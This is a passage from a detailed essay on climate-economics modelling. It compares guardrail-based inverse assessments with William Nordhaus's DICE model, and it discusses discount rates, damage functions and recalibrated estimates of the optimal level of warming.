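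The reply works in principle, but it weakens the case for the window they had just computed. They admit in a footnote that temperature and its rate of change are of limited use by this standard. Their model produces smooth curves, so its limits make sense only for the underlying trend. They also suggest that staying inside a broad corridor may be easier than following one exact optimal path. That is plausible, but they did not model a government that measures the climate and adjusts its policy in response.

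In *Bumping against a gas ceiling*, Dowlatabadi (2000) used his model ICAM-3 to estimate that the world had at most a 25 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C and its rate below 0.015°C a year over the next century. This limit on the rate was somewhat stricter than the council's. Part of the difficulty was that if climate policy becomes too expensive in some region, people there may rebel against the taxes and abandon it, which makes the global limit harder to keep. Dowlatabadi also argued that a physical ceiling avoids disputes about cost, discounting and fairness. A wider window would improve the odds, but it would reopen the argument about where the limits should be.

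### Later windows, some of them empty

The council had used temperature as a proxy for harm to nature. Later researchers tried to set limits on the harm itself. *Impacts Analysis for Inverse Integrated Assessments of Climate Change* (Füssel, 2003) describes ICLIPS as the first integrated assessment model to use guardrails. The model's builders ran detailed models of vegetation, crops and water supply for many possible climates and condensed the results into curves. A user can set a limit on vegetation loss, for example, and read off the climates that stay within it.

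The IPCC (2007) reported some of the results. If emissions followed business as usual until 2040, the world could no longer prevent climate change from transforming 30 percent or more of its ecosystems. To keep South Asia from losing more than 10 percent of its potential crop yield, emission cuts had to start by 2015, though this date depended on a single climate model's regional forecast. Zickfeld and Bruckner, in *Reducing the Risk of Abrupt Climate Change*, computed corridors that would preserve the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. Limits like these are closer to what people care about than a global temperature is, but calculating them adds the errors of regional climate and impact models to those of the global model.

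When Petschel-Held and colleagues halved the speed limit on warming to 0.1°C per decade and kept the 2 percent limit on yearly emissions cuts, no path satisfied both, so the window was empty. They also found that relaxing the speed limit a little allowed more options than permitting faster cuts, so they advised negotiators to concentrate on the speed limit.

The council's own limits fared no better when Kvale, Zickfeld and colleagues (2012) tested a newer version of them in *Carbon Dioxide Emission Pathways Avoiding Dangerous Ocean Impacts*. They joined a climate model to the economic part of DICE, without its climate damages. No cut in carbon dioxide could keep warming below 0.2°C per decade in the first years of the century, mainly because of other greenhouse gases, so they dropped that limit from the rest of the study. Cuts in carbon dioxide alone could keep warming below 2°C only if a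 doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes no more than 3°C of warming.

The three equations from 1999 imply an even more sensitive climate, with about 3.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. They still allowed plenty of further emissions because they started from 1995, before another decade and more of emissions, and ignored the other greenhouse gases. WBGU (1997) had already found that the council's preferred path stayed within the guardrails only if other gases were cut along with carbon dioxide.

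Kvale and colleagues then assumed that countries could raise the share of emissions avoided by at most 1.33 percentage points a year. They took this pace from Germany after reunification, the same episode the council had used to judge what loss a country can bear. If a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, which the IPCC considered the most likely value, the window was empty. Opening it would require the share to grow by 4.5 points a year, more than three times as fast. Kvale and colleagues had already dropped one guardrail because nobody could meet it, and a limit that is dropped for that reason is weaker than "intolerable" implies.

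They also compared the cheapest paths to 2°C under rates of pure time preference from 0.1 to 4.5 percent a year, and found that yearly emissions changed by less than 1 GtC. The discount rate can greatly change a cost-benefit optimum, but it has little influence here because the tight limit leaves few paths to choose from. It matters more once the limit is relaxed. Kvale and colleagues note that one can read a guardrail as a damage function that is zero up to the limit and enormous beyond it. That function is hard to believe as a description of the real climate, which is why the satisficing defence matters.

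The inverse method is still in use. Pfleiderer, Frölicher and colleagues (2025) propose starting from the risks that particular places want to avoid and working back to global emissions, and they discuss the value judgements involved in choosing those risks. Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, extended the method to four limits at once: 2°C of warming, 5 centimetres of sea level rise per decade, a fall of 0.2 in ocean pH, and the survival of Arctic summer sea ice. They generated a large set of possible futures and ran them through 1,500 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with what scientists know. They then counted the versions in which at least one of these futures stayed within the limits.

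Bossy and colleagues considered a case in which emissions peak in 2030 and reach net zero only after 2050, and people learn to remove up to 10 GtC a year from the air. They found a path that stays below 2°C for 80 percent of the model versions, but one that meets all four limits for only 35 percent. Most of the drop comes from the sea ice limit. Even on its own, it can be met in just 37 percent of the versions, because summer sea ice probably disappears at around 1.7°C. If emissions reach net zero before 2050, the figures for 2°C and for all four limits rise to 90 and 55 percent. Without carbon removal, they are 11 and 4 percent, even if emissions peak in 2025.

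These figures are optimistic. Bossy and colleagues set no limit on cost and allow more carbon removal than the world's entire emissions in 1995. Their percentages, which they call "safety levels", measure how often some path exists that meets the limits, although the term usually means the probability that a given policy keeps a limit. The path that works can differ from one version of the model to the next, and nobody knows which version is closest to the real planet. If governments had to fix one path in advance, its chance of meeting all four limits would be at most 35 percent and probably lower.

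## DICE: how a model arrives at an optimal temperature

The German council and its successors set limits on warming first and then looked for emissions paths that kept to them. William Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) instead produces a temperature as one of its results, and it contains no limit on warming unless the user adds one.

DICE builds on a theory of growth that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, in which a society gives up some consumption today to build machines and factories so that it can consume more later. DICE adds a second kind of investment, in which the society gives up consumption to cut emissions and the return is the damage it avoids. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, explains that the planner in DICE makes only two decisions in each period: how much to consume and what share of emissions to avoid.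 The equations determine everything else.

### The chain of equations

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, published the current version, DICE-2023. It starts in 2020 and moves forward in steps of five years. The planner tries to make this sum as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all periods of L × [c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] × Π

L is population, c is consumption per person, φ (phi) is the elasticity written as η in the Ramsey rule, and Π is the discount factor.

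The discount rate in DICE-2023 reflects more than pure time preference. Uncertainty about economic growth lowers the rate for distant dates, while investment risk raises it. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that investments in cutting emissions carry half the market risk of the economy as a whole. Investors demand an extra 5 percentage points a year for the full risk, so half of it adds 2.5 points to a riskless return of 2 percent. The rate therefore starts at 4.5 percent and declines over time.

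Output depends on capital K, labour L and productivity A, which is how much people can make from a given amount of both:

output = (1 − abatement share) × (1 − damage share) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

The modellers set in advance how fast productivity grows. The exponents and the numbers in the damage and abatement formulas below come from the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*.

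Production causes emissions:

emissions = (carbon intensity × output before losses + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

The control rate μ (mu) is the share of carbon dioxide emissions that the planner avoids. The planner applies the same rate to most other greenhouse gases. Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output, falls by 1.5 percent a year at first even without climate policy.

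The emissions then enter a simple carbon cycle. Land and oceans take up part of the carbon, but that share shrinks as they absorb more. In a comparison of large carbon-cycle models, 30 percent of a burst of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the atmosphere after a century, compared with 70 percent of a burst of 5,000 billion tonnes. The new version of DICE includes this effect, which earlier versions left out, though Barrage and Nordhaus say it tracks the largest bursts poorly.

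Carbon dioxide in the air traps heat, and the planet warms:

extra heat = 3.93 × log₂(CO₂ now / CO₂ in 1765) + heat from other sources

eventual warming = 0.764 × extra heat

If carbon dioxide doubles, the logarithm is 1, the extra heat is 3.93 watts per square metre and the eventual warming is 3.0°C. The full warming takes a long time because the deep ocean heats up slowly.

Warming, T, then reduces output:

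damage share = 0.003467 × T²

This gives a loss of 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C. Of the 3.1 percent, published damage estimates account for 1.6 points and a separate study of tipping points in the climate system accounts for 1.0. Barrage and Nordhaus added the other 0.5 by judgement, to cover impacts that are missing from the literature or cannot yet be measured reliably. Losses in DICE depend only on the level of warming, whereas the German council had tied them mainly to its speed. A world that reaches 2°C in thirty years therefore loses the same share of output that year as one that took a century.

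Cutting emissions also reduces output:

abatement share = θ × μ^2.6

The factor θ (theta) is the cost of eliminating all emissions. It was 10.9 percent of output in 2020 and falls to 2.7 percent by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper and the economy uses less carbon. Because of the exponent, each additional cut costs more than the one before, so avoiding half of all emissions costs only about a sixth as much as avoiding all of them.

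The output left after both losses goes to consumption and investment. Investment adds to the capital stock, which raises output and emissions in the next period, when the same steps repeat.

### When the planner stops cutting

As in any cost-benefit optimum, the planner in DICE cuts emissions until the cost of avoiding one more tonne, the marginal cost of abatement, equals the harm that tonne would do. That harm is all the later damage from the tonne, discounted to the year of its emission, which economists call the social cost of carbon. Cai notes that the two are equal only while the control rate is free to move, so the equality can fail when the planner has already reached the highest rate the model permits.

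The published results roughly satisfy the condition. DICE assumes that by 2050 a set of clean technologies could replace all remaining fossil fuel at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. With the exponent of 2.6, the last tonne avoided costs $515 × μ^1.6. The optimal control rate μ for 2050 is 39 percent, which gives $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report an optimal carbon price of $115 for that year and a social cost of carbon of $125, so the two sides of the condition agree to within about a tenth.

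The social cost of carbon was originally a by-product of modelling. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) recalls puzzling over a set of shadow prices on the first printout of a model he published in the 1970s. He came to read them as the carbon tax that would lead markets to follow the optimal path.

### From 1992 to 2023

*An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases* (Nordhaus, 1992) presented the first DICE model and used it to compare five policies. It found that a modest carbon tax was efficient, while rigid policies to stabilize emissions or the climate imposed significant net costs. According to *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk* (Dietz and Stern, 2014), the best policy avoided 10 percent of emissions at first and 15 percent late in the 21st century. Cuts of that size would slow warming only a little.

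A quarter of a century later, the recommended cuts were larger, but the optimum was still far above the limits governments had adopted. In the version of DICE used for the Nobel lecture, warming passed 4°C by 2100 without climate policy and rose to "over 3°C" under the optimal policy. A commentary from the London School of Economics gives the optimum in the Nobel-era model as 3.5°C in 2100 and 4°C in the following century.

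Nordhaus argued in the lecture that fixed targets are a questionable approach because they ignore the cost of meeting them. If reaching 1.5°C meant deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, he said, it would be like burning down a village to save it. He agreed that the world should aim for a low temperature if it turned out to be easy to reach.

He also tried a softer limit, on average warming over a long period. The optimal path was close to one that keeps every 200-year average at or below 2°C. A limit on the average could make sense for harms that depend on lasting warmth, such as the melting of ice sheets, but it would not protect a coral reef that dies in the hottest decade.

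In DICE-2023, the optimum for 2100 is 2.6°C, and current policy leads to 3.6°C. Both figures measure warming from 1765, so they are slightly higher than the usual ones. The drop of almost a degree is striking because warming in 2100 should be one of the steadier results. *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy* (Dietz and Venmans, 2018) found that the optimal peak temperature is sensitive to several uncertain numbers, but that the world approaches the peak so slowly that optimal warming in 2100 varies much less.

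Higher damages explain part of the drop. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new damage coefficient as almost twice the old one, although the 3.1 percent loss at 3°C is only about one and a half times the 2 percent that Nordhaus gave in his lecture. When Nordhaus multiplied damages by 3.5 in the older model, the optimum still reached 3°C in 2100, so much of the drop must have come from other revisions. One revision lets the planner cut most greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, as well as carbon dioxide from land use, all of which earlier versions treated as beyond control. The "optimal temperature" therefore also depends on which emissions the modellers let the planner cut.

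### The wealth hill is flat

Barrage and Nordhaus compared the optimum with three other policies. In the table, "Paris pledges" means that countries keep the promises they had made by 2022 and continue to tighten their policies at a similar pace. The gain is the increase in the present value of all future consumption, in 2019 dollars.

| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Emissions avoided in 2100 | Damages in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policy |
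|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6°C | 10% | 22% | 4.4% | none |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3°C | 27% | 57% | 3.1% | $85.4 trillion |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6°C | 39% | 84% | 2.3% | $119.7 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 55% | 99% | 1.4% | $107.3 trillion |

The 2°C limit delivers 90 percent of the gain from the optimum. The remaining $12.4 trillion is about 0.2 percent of the present value of all future consumption, which is more than $6,500 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that the totals are close because "the wealth hill is flat" at the top. Near the optimum, avoiding another tonne of emissions costs only slightly more than the harm it would do, so a planner who cuts somewhat too much wastes only that small difference on each extra tonne.

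The flatness is easiest to see in a single year. In 2100 the optimal policy avoids 84 percent of emissions, which costs 1.7 percent of output by the abatement formula, and the 2°C limit avoids 99 percent, which costs 2.6 percent. With damages included, the total loss is about 4 percent of output under both policies. But in 2050 abatement costs nearly two and a half times as much under the 2°C limit as at the optimum, and much of the limit's benefit arrives after 2100, when discounting reduces its value.

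Missing the optimum costs more per degree on the warm side than on the cool side. The extended Paris pledges end the century about 0.4°C above the optimum and fall $34 trillion short of it, nearly three times the shortfall of the 2°C limit, which ends 0.6°C below. The comparison is imperfect because 43 percent of emissions remain uncontrolled in 2100 on the Paris path and the planet keeps warming afterwards. But it is consistent with damages that grow with the square of temperature.

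These results weaken Nordhaus's objection to targets, at least for 2°C. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that the limit isn't optimal in the model because damages don't jump at 2°C. But the limit's cost in the model is low, and a government that fears harms missing from the damage function could treat the 0.2 percent as an insurance premium, much as Ciriacy-Wantrup treated the cost of a safe minimum standard.

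The $12.4 trillion premium for 2°C is low partly because the model assumes ideal policy, with every country taking part from 2025 and charging the same price for carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus call this highly optimistic. Nordhaus suggested in his lecture that realistic policies might double the cost of abatement, which would add the most cost where countries have to cut emissions most. The real premium is therefore probably higher, though the model doesn't show by how much.

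### Why the model rules out 1.5°C

Barrage and Nordhaus call the 1.5°C limit infeasible in DICE-2023. Staying below it would require emissions to fall almost to zero within five years. They say this would take either a fall in world output of around 75 percent or a rise of at least 50 percentage points in the share of emissions avoided within a decade. They consider both far outside what an economic model can describe.

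This verdict depends on limits built into the model. The control rate starts at 5 percent in 2020 and can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, so it cannot reach 100 percent before 2060. It also cannot exceed 100 percent before 2120, so until then the world cannot pass 1.5°C and come back down by removing more carbon than it emits. The model also excludes cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.

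The speed limit of 2.4 points a year is not especially strict, since it is almost twice the pace that Kvale and colleagues took from Germany after reunification. The ban on net removal before 2120 is more debatable, and Bossy and colleagues assumed large removals well before then. "Infeasible" in DICE therefore means out of reach at the fastest pace the modellers consider realistic. It doesn't mean that 1.5°C would cost more than it is worth, because the model rules out the target before comparing its costs and benefits. In effect, Barrage and Nordhaus have added a guardrail on the pace of cuts, as Petschel-Held and colleagues did, and no emissions path that meets the model's constraints keeps warming to 1.5°C.

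### Damages beyond the data

The sharpest dispute about DICE concerns the damage function. Dietz and Stern object that modellers fit it to studies that mostly cover warming of 2.5 to 3°C, and that there is no evidence on total damage at higher temperatures. Nordhaus originally chose a quadratic curve largely for convenience. With the values in use when Dietz and Stern wrote, the world would lose half its output only after about 18°C of warming. At 4°C, a temperature that has probably not been normal for at least 10 million years, it would lose only 4 percent. With the 2023 coefficient, losing half of output would take 12°C of warming, which is also hard to believe.

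Nordhaus has never claimed much certainty about that part of the curve. Dietz and Stern quote him as calling such functions "placeholders subject to further research". In the Nobel lecture he answered three complaints. He rejected the charge that DICE ignores catastrophe, since its damages include an extra amount for unlikely disasters. He said there was no serious evidence that damages have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are much more likely than a normal bell curve suggests, as some economists fear. He accepted that the model puts a price on everything, including health and drowned island cultures, and that people have moral grounds to object, but argued that a rough value is better than leaving these losses out.

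The last reply is persuasive for health, where leaving out a loss amounts to valuing it at zero. The reply on fat tails is weaker. Evidence of extreme damage will be scarce until such damage happens, so the lack of evidence is little guide to how likely it is. The 2023 revision also depends heavily on a few choices. Almost half of the 3.1 percent loss at 3°C comes from a single study of tipping points and the modellers' half-point adjustment.

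Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the damage function for warming of up to 4°C and consider it poorly suited to anything higher. They also note that a smooth curve does not reflect possible thresholds. In the working paper, they defend its use by arguing that their scenarios stay within the range for the first hundred years. This defense works for the comparison between 2.6°C and 2°C, since both paths stay well below 4°C. It works less well for the $119.7 trillion figure, which compares the optimum with current policy, under which the planet keeps warming. If damages rise more steeply above 4°C than the function implies, the gain from acting is larger than the model's estimate.

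### Whose discount rate?

Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, disagrees with Nordhaus more fundamentally about discounting. Cai puts their annual factors for pure time preference at 0.999 for Stern and 0.985 for DICE-2016. Stern therefore gives people's well-being a century from now 90 percent of its present weight, while Nordhaus gives it less than a quarter. Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, describes Nordhaus's discount rates as among the highest in climate economics and a key reason he has always called the 2°C limit sub-optimal.

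In his lecture, Nordhaus contrasts two ways of choosing a discount rate. Stern's prescriptive approach bases the rate on how much weight later generations deserve, and usually leads to a rate of around 1 percent. Nordhaus takes a descriptive approach. Money spent on the climate could have gone into other investments, so he uses their return as the benchmark, which is about 5 percent including risk. At that rate, $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in a century. If the same $1,000 spent on abatement prevents only $50,000 of damage, people living then would have been better off with the ordinary investment.

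They would be better off only if someone made that investment and passed the proceeds on to them. A government that declines to cut emissions doesn't usually set up a fund for the people warming will harm. The descriptive method also limits what "optimal" can mean. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus write that they aren't arguing that existing incomes are fair, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. If the discount rate only describes how markets behave, the resulting temperature is the one that fits those markets, which doesn't settle whether governments should aim for it.

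The results depend heavily on the discount rate. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $32 a tonne with a constant discount rate of 5 percent and $485 with a rate of 1 percent. The 2.5-point addition for risk therefore matters too, and Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for it is thin. They also find that the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 percent, or if damages are about three times as high.

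### Growth that damages cannot reach

Dietz and Stern kept a discount rate of 4.5 percent, which they consider too high, to find out whether DICE could support deep emissions cuts without changing its ethical assumptions. They challenged its assumption about growth instead. In DICE, warming reduces each year's output but does not slow productivity growth. In the standard model of the time, people in 2205 were more than fifteen times as rich as people in 2005, even if nobody controlled emissions.

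A storm that destroys a port reduces output that year and the next, because the port is still missing. Dietz and Stern therefore let part of the damage from warming fall on the causes of growth. In one version of their model, warming destroys capital, and in the other it erodes productivity, including skills and know-how. They combined each version with steeper damage functions, and in one case with a more sensitive climate. The table gives the share of emissions that the planner should have avoided in 2015, which was 15.8 percent in standard DICE.

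| Assumption about damages | Warming harms capital | Warming harms productivity |
|---|---|---|
| As in standard DICE | 21.3% | 27.2% |
| Half of output lost at 6°C | 23.5% | 29.0% |
| Half of output lost at 4°C | 34.2% | 39.6% |
| Half lost at 6°C, and doubling CO₂ warms the planet by 6°C | 36.0% | 43.2% |

The first row is the most informative, because the damage in any one year is the same as in DICE and only its after-effects differ. That change alone raises the optimal emissions cut by a third in one version and by more than two thirds in the other. The bottom rows depend on much bolder assumptions. If half of output is lost at 4°C and nobody cuts emissions, living standards peak before 2100 and end up around or below today's level by 2205. Dietz and Stern argue that losing half of output at 4°C may be no less plausible than losing 4 percent, though they do not present this outcome as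 a forecast.

They caution that DICE has no cost for changing course quickly, so cuts as large as these in the first year might be impossible. DICE-2023 limits the pace of cuts and has higher damages. But it still treats productivity growth as given, so their main objection still applies.

### What faster growth does to the optimum

Growth could also turn out faster than DICE assumes. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an artificial intelligence sector to DICE-2023. In the model, AI raises output by speeding up innovation and letting machines take over more tasks, but its data centres use a lot of energy. AI also helps the rest of the economy emit less per dollar and helps people adapt to warming, which could reduce the loss at 3°C from 3.1 to 1.8 percent of output.

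They considered two futures, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did and one in which it brings a new industrial revolution. They had little direct evidence for the second case and based it on past industrial revolutions. They also replaced the changing discount rate of DICE-2023 with a constant one, so their results are best compared with one another.

| | DICE without AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
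|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Peak warming this century, weak climate policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Peak warming this century, optimum | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Optimal carbon tax in 2025, per tonne | $69 | $53 | $36 |
| Optimal carbon tax in 2100, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |

In the industrial-revolution case, the best policy eliminates all emissions by 2100, whereas standard DICE still allows 23 percent of them. Yet optimal warming is 0.7°C higher, because a larger economy emits more before it reaches zero and better adaptation makes each degree less harmful. Discounting probably contributes too, since faster growth raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule, which leads the planner to cut emissions slowly at first and steeply later. A forecast of rapid growth can therefore justify more warming even if beliefs about the climate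 stay the same.

Faster growth also makes the 2°C limit more expensive relative to the optimum. Ye and colleagues express the losses from AI's effect on the climate, including the cost of abatement, as a share of consumption in standard DICE. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the loss is 0.3 percent at the optimum and 0.8 percent under the limit. If it brings an industrial revolution, the losses are 1.0 and 2.6 percent. But that world is also far richer, and keeping to 2°C would use up only about 3 percent of its gain from AI. Under weak climate policy, warming would offset roughly a quarter of the gain. That path passes 4°C this century and later approaches 7°C, which takes it outside the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damages.

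The damage function matters even more than growth. Ye and colleagues kept the industrial-revolution case but replaced the damage function with each of two alternatives from a recent literature survey. The optimal peak warming for this century was 4.5°C with one and 2.0°C with the other.

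## Recalibrated models that put the optimum near or below 2°C

Before DICE-2023 lowered the optimum to 2.6°C, other economists had revised earlier versions of the model and found even lower optima. In 2020, Hänsel and colleagues kept the basic design of DICE-2016 but replaced the parts they considered outdated, one by one. Their final optimum was 2.0°C with Nordhaus's own discounting and lower with the discounting most experts favour.

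### From 3.5°C to 2°C

The table gives the optimal warming in 2100 after each change, with the earlier changes kept in place. The two middle columns combine the 173 experts' views on discounting in two different ways. The last column is the social cost of carbon per tonne in 2020 under Nordhaus's discounting.

| Change to DICE-2016 | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert path | Median expert view | Social cost of carbon |
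|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C | $39 |
| New carbon cycle | 3.27°C | 2.93°C | 2.43°C | $25 |
| New temperature response | 2.97°C | 2.61°C | 2.14°C | $25 |
| Higher damages | 2.24°C | 2.02°C | 1.71°C | $76 |
| Lower emissions of other gases | 1.98°C | 1.75°C | 1.44°C | $72 |
| Carbon removal from 2050 | 2.01°C | 1.75°C | 1.38°C | $70 |
| Limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C | $82 |

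The new carbon cycle and temperature response correct the climate science in DICE-2016. That model appears to assume the weak carbon uptake that would follow emissions of about 5,000 billion tonnes, roughly five times what the Paris limits allow, so it leaves too much carbon in the air when used to study a low target. Its surface temperature also responds too slowly in the early decades and too fast later.

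These corrections lower the optimum to just below 3°C, but they also lower the social cost of carbon by more than a third. The optimum falls because low temperatures are cheaper to reach in the corrected model, even though an extra tonne of emissions appears to do less harm than before.

Higher damage estimates, by contrast, raise the carbon price. Nordhaus had fitted his damage function to 36 published estimates as if they were independent, although several came from the same small group of authors. Howard and Sterner reviewed the literature again in 2017, corrected for this duplication and added 25 percent for non-market losses. The estimated loss at 3°C rose from 2.1 to 6.7 percent of output, which lowered the optimum to 2.2°C and tripled the social cost of carbon. According to Hänsel and colleagues, Nordhaus agrees that these damages lower the optimum by about 1°C, but DICE-2023 still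 uses much lower damages.

Hänsel and colleagues also tried a damage function from the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives a loss of only 2.9 percent at 3°C but 50 percent at 6°C. It led to much weaker climate policy than Howard and Sterner's function did, because the optimal paths stay so far below 6°C that the catastrophic losses never occur in the model. A real planner who aims for 3°C runs some risk of ending up much higher, but DICE run without uncertainty leaves out that risk.

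The case for 1.5°C depends on the next change. DICE-2016 takes the warming from methane and other gases as given. Hänsel and colleagues replaced its path with a lower one from REMIND, a larger energy and climate model, using a scenario with strict climate policy. They argue that a world with high carbon prices would cut these gases too, which is reasonable. But because the path comes from outside the model, the calculation includes the benefits of the cuts without their cost. The scenario also already assumes that warming will be limited to roughly the level the calculation then finds optimal. With this change, 1.5°C became the best policy under a third of the 173 experts' views, up from none.

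Allowing net carbon removal earlier hardly changes the optimal temperature. DICE-2016 doesn't let the world remove more carbon than it emits until 2160. Hänsel and colleagues changed that date to 2050, and the temperature in 2100 changed by less than 0.1°C, because the planner mostly used the new option to delay emission cuts. They then limited how fast the world can decarbonize, letting yearly cuts grow by at most 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year until 2045, which raised the temperature slightly.

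### Two ways to combine 173 experts

Each expert in the survey gave a value for pure time preference and one for the elasticity. For the "median expert view", Hänsel and colleagues took the median of each input separately and ran the model once with that pair. For the "median expert path", they ran the model 173 times, once with each expert's pair, and took the median temperature at each date.

The results can differ a good deal, as three invented experts show. With growth at 2 percent a year, their discount rates are:

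| Expert | Pure time preference | Elasticity | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 | 4% |
| B | 3% | 0.5 | 4% |
| C | 0.5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Median of each column | 0.5% | 1 | 4% |

Experts A and B both want a rate of 4 percent, for different reasons. That rate wins if the three vote on it directly, but if they vote on each input separately, C wins both votes and the rate is 2.5 percent. Among the real experts too, the median view leads to less warming than the median path. Hänsel and colleagues offer a voting justification for each method and don't claim that either is better. The median path seems the safer summary of what experts would accept, because it follows from complete views that people actually hold, while the median view combines two answers that few respondents may have given together.

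In the fully updated model, 76 percent of the experts' views on discounting lead to an optimum below 2°C in 2100, and 32 percent to one below 1.5°C, with everything else in the model held fixed. These shares do not measure the chance that 2°C is the right target or show that three quarters of the experts endorsed it. Most of the experts rejected the simple Ramsey rule, for reasons such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of nature. They typically recommended lower discount rates than the rule gives with their own inputs, so the model may understate how strict a policy they would support.

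### Other routes to a low optimum

Howard and Sterner estimated damages by combining earlier studies. Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, used historical data on economic growth instead. Marshall Burke and colleagues had compared countries' growth in warmer and cooler years and found that heat beyond a certain point slows it. Glanemann and colleagues adjusted the damage function in DICE-2013 until the model's scenario without climate policy reproduced that relationship. With the adjusted function, the optimal warming was 2°C.

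They repeated the calculation with 1,000 damage functions, each based on a random resampling of the historical data. If a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 2.9°C, the median optimum is 2.1°C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3°C. They call the result robust, although this range is wide. If the doubling causes 4°C of warming, the median optimum rises to 2.5°C, because keeping a more sensitive climate below 2°C costs much more.

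*New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) builds damage functions from models of physical impacts and runs them in three integrated assessment models of differing complexity. It estimates that 3°C of warming would cost 10 to 12 percent of output by 2100, compared with about 2 percent if warming stays well below 2°C. With central estimates of damages and discount rates, the optimum is below 2°C, and the benefits of climate policy are 1.5 to 3.9 times its costs. These estimates leave out health, biodiversity and tipping points. The study is probably the best independent support for a low optimum, because neither its damages nor its result depends on DICE alone.

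Carbon removal is another possible route to a lower optimum. DICE treats removal as an emissions cut of more than 100 percent, at the same marginal cost as ordinary abatement. Oddly, this means that once the control rate passes 100 percent, a larger and dirtier economy removes more carbon. Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions*, made removal a separate decision with its own costs, which they took from the IPCC's review of the technologies. Even the first tonne removed costs something, and the price rises steeply as the amount grows. They found an optimum between 1.5 and 2°C, with peak removal roughly equal to the world's current carbon dioxide emissions.

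But Rebonato and colleagues also used Howard and Sterner's damages and corrected the climate module, the same two changes that brought Hänsel and colleagues' optimum most of the way down to 2°C. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that large-scale removal belongs in an optimal policy than that removal makes the optimum low. It also requires the removal industry, which barely exists, to grow to the scale of the world's present emissions.

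### Damage to growth or to the level of output

The total harm from a warmer climate depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year and then warms permanently by one degree. If the extra degree lowers the level of output by 1 percent, people 80 years later are 1 percent poorer than they would have been. If it lowers yearly growth from 2 to 1 percent, they are 55 percent poorer. Under either assumption, output in the first year is about 1 percent lower than it would have been.

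Researchers can in principle use past weather to tell whether heat damages the level of output or its growth. After a single hot year, output should return to its old path if the damage is to the level, and stay below it if the damage is to growth. In practice, wars, booms and financial crises obscure the pattern. Dietz and Stern showed how much the choice between the two matters in DICE, and it matters as much in the statistical studies that modellers now use to estimate damages.

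Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, compared three such studies on the same national data. They projected the loss of world output in 2100 under very high emissions, relative to low emissions. They then repeated each projection, adding worldwide weather to each country's own weather.

| Statistical model | Median loss, local weather only | Median loss, global weather added |
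|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | 28% | 86% |
| Kotz and colleagues | 11% | 40% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 4% | 19% |

In the Burke model, the temperature itself affects growth, so the loss builds up for as long as the heat lasts. The Kahn model counts only departures from the recent average, so people eventually adapt to any climate. The Kotz model also assumes full adaptation, but it can take longer. With local weather alone, the loss in the Burke model is seven times that in the Kahn model, and much of the gap probably comes from their different assumptions about how long heat affects growth.

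Neal and colleagues think global weather matters because trade usually protects a country from a bad year. A country whose harvest fails can import food, unless harvests are failing in many places at once. When they fitted a new damage function for DICE-2023 to all three models with global weather, the optimum fell from 2.7°C to 1.7°C. The 1.7°C figure is a compromise, because the function blends projections based on incompatible views of whether people can adapt at all.

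In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimated the effect of global temperature from unexpected changes in the global mean, which come from causes such as El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle. Earlier studies compared countries in the same year, which cancels out anything that affects all of them together. In data on 173 countries since 1960, a 1°C shock lowered world output per person by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent.

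Such a shock partly fades, so they estimated the effect of a permanent one-degree rise by dividing the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated extra warmth. The estimated loss was 22 percent, or 34 percent in a longer record of 43 countries that begins in 1860. When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, the loss was only about 3 percent. They attribute the difference mainly to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature much more closely than local temperature and account for about half the effect. They found no evidence that trade alone could explain the gap, contrary to what Neal and colleagues suspect.

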